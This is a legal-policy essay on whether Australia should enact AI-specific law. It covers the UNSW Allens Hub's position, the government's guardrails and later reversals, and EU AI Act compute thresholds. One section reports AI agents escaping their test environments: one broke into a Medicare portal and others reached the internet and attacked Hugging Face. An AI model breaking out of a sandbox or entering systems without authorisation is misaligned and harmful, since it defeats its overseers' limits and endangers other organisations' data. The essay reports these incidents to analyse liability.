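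A model card is a short document that describes a machine learning model's type, training data, test results and known biases. The hub wants the federal government to publish model cards for the generative AI it uses, and to require suppliers to provide them. It also supports a general duty of transparency. A purchasing rule on model cards can supplement that duty but could not replace it, because a program like Robodebt has no training data to describe.

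The hub goes further for models that public bodies adapt for their own purposes. It suggests that one way to manage the risks is to require those bodies to publish the data they used to adapt the model and its weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. But the same submission warns about attacks that extract personal information from models. If a health department had used patient records, publishing them would reveal personal information without any attack. The hub does not say how the proposal would deal with this.

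### Whose position it is and whether it has changed

The July 2023 submission cites Bennett Moses's 2013 article and 2017 chapter on technology as a regulatory target, and its central argument is plainly hers. Katharine Kemp, Annabelle Lee, Kayleen Manwaring and Rob Nicholls signed it with her. The submission states that it gives the researchers' views, not an institutional position. The hub used similar wording in other submissions, so the disclaimer does not suggest a disagreement over AI. But the hub had 63 members, including research students, according to UNSW Allens Hub's *Annual Report* (2024), and it would be wrong to treat the submission as the view of all of them or of UNSW.

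The hub wrote it with the UNSW Business School's Regulatory Laboratory. The submission discloses that Google was the laboratory's main external funder. A large AI company might well prefer a country without an AI Act, so readers have some reason for caution. But Bennett Moses had held these views for years, and several of the proposals would be unwelcome to a company that earns its money from personal data. The hub's May 2024 submission, written with UNSW's Disability Innovation Institute and without the laboratory, takes the same position.

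The hub made a submission to a South Australian inquiry in August 2023, and Bennett Moses and her colleagues repeated the argument to New South Wales that October. In May 2024 the hub was more direct about Europe, saying that the EU's AI Act "undoubtedly has merits" but depends on an idea of AI from one moment in time. It quoted the Swiss paper again. It also discussed problems particular to generative AI. For example, freedom of information laws let people request government "records", but a language model stores information as associations between words, so it contains no record to hand over. Even so, the hub warned against rushing to legislate on AI alone, especially over disinformation.

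The hub closed three weeks later. According to UNSW, Bennett Moses co-wrote a submission in 2025 to an inquiry into AI in Victoria's courts and tribunals, a narrower subject than whether to have an AI Act. It is unclear whether she has changed her mind about having an Act since 2024.

The government's position has changed more visibly. In December 2025 it chose to rely on existing laws (Reuters, *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules*, 2025). In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, and Baker McKenzie expected the supporting legislation to reach parliament in early 2027.

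## The case for AI-specific law and where the two sides part

In September 2024, three months after the hub closed, the Australian government proposed the kind of law the hub had advised against. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, set out ten mandatory "guardrails" for companies that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, test systems before and after release, make human intervention possible and keep records for outside checks. People affected by a system could challenge its use or its results. Low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries, would be exempt.

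The department offered three ways to make the guardrails binding. Parliament could add them to existing laws one field at a time, pass a framework law and amend other laws to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. The hub would presumably have preferred the first option, but even then, who had to comply would have depended on a definition of AI.

### What general law has trouble reaching

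Australian discrimination law applies to an employer who unfairly rejects a woman. But an employer that bought its hiring model from another company may be unable to access the training data or correct the model. The hub's proposed duty to test would reveal the problem, but the employer might be able to do little except stop using the model.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources pointed out that Australia had few rules on how companies build AI, although it had such rules for gene and nuclear technology. One proposed guardrail would have required developers to give businesses further down the supply chain the information they needed to manage risks. In September 2026, a British human rights committee also called for AI legislation because existing law did not deal with the complexity of an AI system's life cycle, from design to use (So, 2026, *Human rights committee urges UK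 government to introduce new AI legislation*).

General law does apply to some developers. Australian consumer law makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by unsafe goods, and it counts software as goods. But those rules do not cover the kind of harm a woman suffers when she misses out on a job interview.

Most law applies to a particular activity, such as hiring or selling insurance, but the same general-purpose language model can write letters, screen job applicants and look for security flaws in software. Some of the risk exists before anyone has chosen a use, so the department proposed a way to classify these models as high-risk in addition to its test based on intended and foreseeable uses.

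The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also has both kinds of rule. It sets duties for high-risk uses, including hiring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested those models. If a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

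A regulator may also need to examine a model before it harms anyone. Courts mostly act after harm has occurred, and a regulator can't tell from a company's marketing whether its model can break into a computer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it. The hub's testing duty would also apply before harm occurred, but the company using the system would do the testing, and would test only for discrimination. General law can also authorise inspections, as it does for medicines, but a regulator would still need to be given that power over models.

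### Australia changes its mind twice

The Senate committee that heard from the hub in May 2024 took the opposing view that November and recommended dedicated AI legislation for the whole economy. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, disagreed with the committee in August 2025. It called for a pause on the guardrails until the government had reviewed the gaps in existing law, and said AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. This is close to Bennett Moses's advice to check existing rules first.

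The government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025. Under the plan, established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, according to *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called this a major reversal. They wrote that the government considered existing law sufficient and thought a new A$30 million AI Safety Institute could help with any minor changes. The hub had wanted much more substantial reform of those laws.

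The government then scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts, as *Australia's official plan for AI safety* reported in March (Bello y Villarino and Fraser 2026). In its April reply to the Senate committee, the government compared AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies (Australian Government 2026). In July it changed course again and announced mandatory national standards and an Office of AI. The law firm White & Case, in its *Australian AI Update*, took this as a sign that the government now believed AI needed its own regulation.

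### Agents that broke out of their tests

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics broke into a website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

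In July, OpenAI agents in a test environment without internet access found a way online and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site people use to share AI models. The agents had concluded that the solution to their test was there, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic said in a September 2026 assessment that the models' instructions had described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

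Gaining unauthorised access to restricted data is already an offence in Australia. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that AI agents are "a poor fit" for this offence. An agent is not a legal person and cannot have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person who deployed it had them. Hattie thought that would be very difficult if nobody had directed or foreseen what the agent did, but did not say whether OpenAI had committed an offence.

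Mark Neely, an Australian technology consultant, argued in *AI regulation* (2026) that existing law is adequate because computer misuse, negligence and disclosure duties already cover an agent that reads what it should not and a company that does not disclose it. That seems too confident for the Medicare case. A negligence claim normally requires damage, and ministers described the direct effects as minor. Australia's main breach-reporting rules apply to the organisation whose data or systems are affected, and that organisation cannot report a break-in it has not noticed.

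In November the government announced six duties for "frontier" AI companies. They would have to keep security controls in place at every stage, deal with major risks, report cybersecurity incidents, allow independent assessment of their models, publish their safety frameworks and adapt as standards change (So, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, 2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). One was to consider changes to criminal law, and the review suggested an offence for a company that develops a harmful AI model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

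An AI Act would not automatically have closed these gaps. The EU's exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was internal to OpenAI, and it is unclear whether the exemption covers a test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but did not.

### Other scholars on the same problem

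The American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard share Bennett Moses's belief that technologies raise recurring legal questions. In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), they argue that scholars who study one technology within one field of law keep reinventing the same analysis. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: how a rule applies, whether it still achieves the right result, and which institution should act. They also want lawmakers to choose openly between permitting a technology until it causes harm and restricting it as a precaution, because the choice affects who bears the losses.

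How cautious a law should be is a separate question from whether it should name AI. Medicines law is precautionary without mentioning AI, while an AI Act could require only a label. Some of the argument over Australia's guardrails was about how cautious to be, which Bennett Moses's classification of legal problems does not settle.

Matthijs Maas, who wrote the 2021 chapter on aligning AI regulation with sociotechnical change, draws on both approaches. He adds six "problem logics", or kinds of problem that recur across uses of AI, including ethical challenges, safety risks, security threats and disruption to governance. An unreliable model and a reliable one used by a criminal may need different laws even if the technology is identical. His approach extends Bennett Moses's ideas but leaves more room for laws about AI than the hub did.

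The 2026 article *Law Proofing the Future* also cautions against statutes written for particular technologies, but it argues for less legislation and more reliance on judges applying the general rules of the common law. In 2003, Bennett Moses saw some of the same advantages in relying on courts. The hub's programme, however, would have required a good deal of legislation, including duties to test for discrimination and an end to the small-business exemption from privacy law. Judges could not have introduced most of these changes themselves.

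### Do the harms depend on AI?

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained why AI needed its own rules by listing features such as autonomy, speed, opacity, realism and versatility. Not all of these are unique to AI. Robodebt, for example, used simple arithmetic to handle cases quickly and in large numbers. The department also cited biased grading algorithms, referring to Britain's 2020 exam results. England's exam regulator had calculated those grades from schools' past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils, using a statistical formula that a law limited to AI might well not have covered.

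Versatility is a better reason for AI-specific law, because older programs rarely did things their makers had not designed them to do. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program he had designed to enter other people's computers. It spread through thousands of machines, and a jury convicted him under an ordinary computer crime statute. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, was doing research on health statistics, and nobody appears to have told it to break in.

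The hub closed two years before the Medicare incident, so we can only infer its reply. It would probably say that a company should answer for any software it fails to control, whatever techniques the software uses. Australian law already takes a similar approach to foreign bribery. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty of an offence if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Parliament could create a comparable offence for software that enters other people's systems, and require companies to tell the owners, without defining AI.

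The duty to allow independent assessment is much harder to write that way. It would be absurdly broad if it applied to all software, and it would come too late for a general-purpose model if it applied only once a company had chosen a use. The hub accepted technology-specific law where the technology itself was the problem, so it might have accepted a narrow rule here. Such a rule would still be much narrower than an AI Act covering hiring, education and other uses.

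### Can a definition or threshold keep up?

The first draft of the EU's AI Act, from April 2021, defined AI by a list of techniques and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added such rules to the draft after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They also replaced the list with a broader test of whether a system infers from its input how to produce its output. Australia's definition changed in much the same way. Its 2023 discussion paper left out expert systems, while its 2024 proposals use the inference test and may include some of them. Robodebt would probably still fall outside the EU definition, which is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people.

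The EU Act also uses a number. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of the model's internal values, or parameters, that it uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text in its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pieces of text for its V3 model. That gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built from V3 with comparatively little further training. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, on several mathematics and coding tests.

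So within six months of the Act taking effect, its threshold was already too narrow if the aim was to catch the most capable models. It may also become too broad as more companies can afford training on this scale. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models above the threshold. The Act lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and change the threshold without a new statute. The American semiconductor chip law had no comparable way to keep up with its industry.

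Australia's experience with gene technology suggests that such updating works, but slowly. Parliament passed the Gene Technology Act in 2000. In 2012 scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of gene editing, and it became unclear whether some edited organisms counted as genetically modified. The Act stayed in force, and seven years later, in 2019, the government changed the regulations to exclude organisms with the simplest kind of edit.

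In its 2023 advice, the hub was willing to put definitions of technology in guidance, so it would probably have objected less to a threshold that an agency can revise than to one fixed in a statute. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound, because supporters of AI-specific law also want details that are easy to change.

The Australian government is trying a definition of frontier AI companies that doesn't use a number. It describes them as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). This wording will not become outdated as a number does, but it compares a model with other models instead of measuring how dangerous it is. A model that can break into government websites doesn't become any safer when a better one comes out. Companies near the boundary would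 also have trouble telling whether the law applied to them.

### One act or many amendments?

Supporters of a single act can argue that it avoids waiting for a dozen separate reforms, but the EU's AI Act has also been slow. It took effect in August 2024, more than three years after the first draft, and the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The rules on high-risk uses such as hiring were due that same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

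A single bill can also fail completely. In 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources cited Canada and the United Kingdom as countries moving towards AI legislation. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, and the British committee was still asking for legislation in September 2026.

Australia's general reforms have also been slow, but some have become law. Parliament changed privacy law in late 2024, and since June 2025 people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, writes that from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*,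 traces this duty to the 2024 reform.

"Computer program" is the kind of wording the hub wanted, although it would not cover a clerk who scored job applications by hand. But the duty is only to disclose, and does not make an employer test its hiring model or give a rejected applicant a way to challenge the result.

In July 2026 the government named five priorities for protecting people from AI harms. The Attorney-General's Department lists a digital duty of care that would make AI companies design for safety, further privacy reform, workplace safety, and possible consumer law changes on matters such as surveillance pricing. MLex's *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026) gives the fifth as a framework for automated decisions. Discrimination law is not one of the five, so the hub's main proposal on hiring models has no obvious place in the programme. By late November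 the government had released draft bills on privacy and the duty of care, according to Neely, who also warned that a piecemeal system "never feels urgent" because each measure looks narrow.

The hub would probably answer that an AI Act would not fix privacy or discrimination law, so parliament would have to amend those laws anyway. The department largely agreed, since it presented all three of its options as additions to work on existing law. That makes speed a weak argument for either side, except where a gap is both urgent and specific to AI models. The government announced the six duties less than seven weeks after revealing the Medicare break-in, but it still has to turn them into law. Bennett Moses's warning about laws written after a single scandal applies here, because duties designed around one company's runaway agent may do little for the woman whose application a hiring model rejected.
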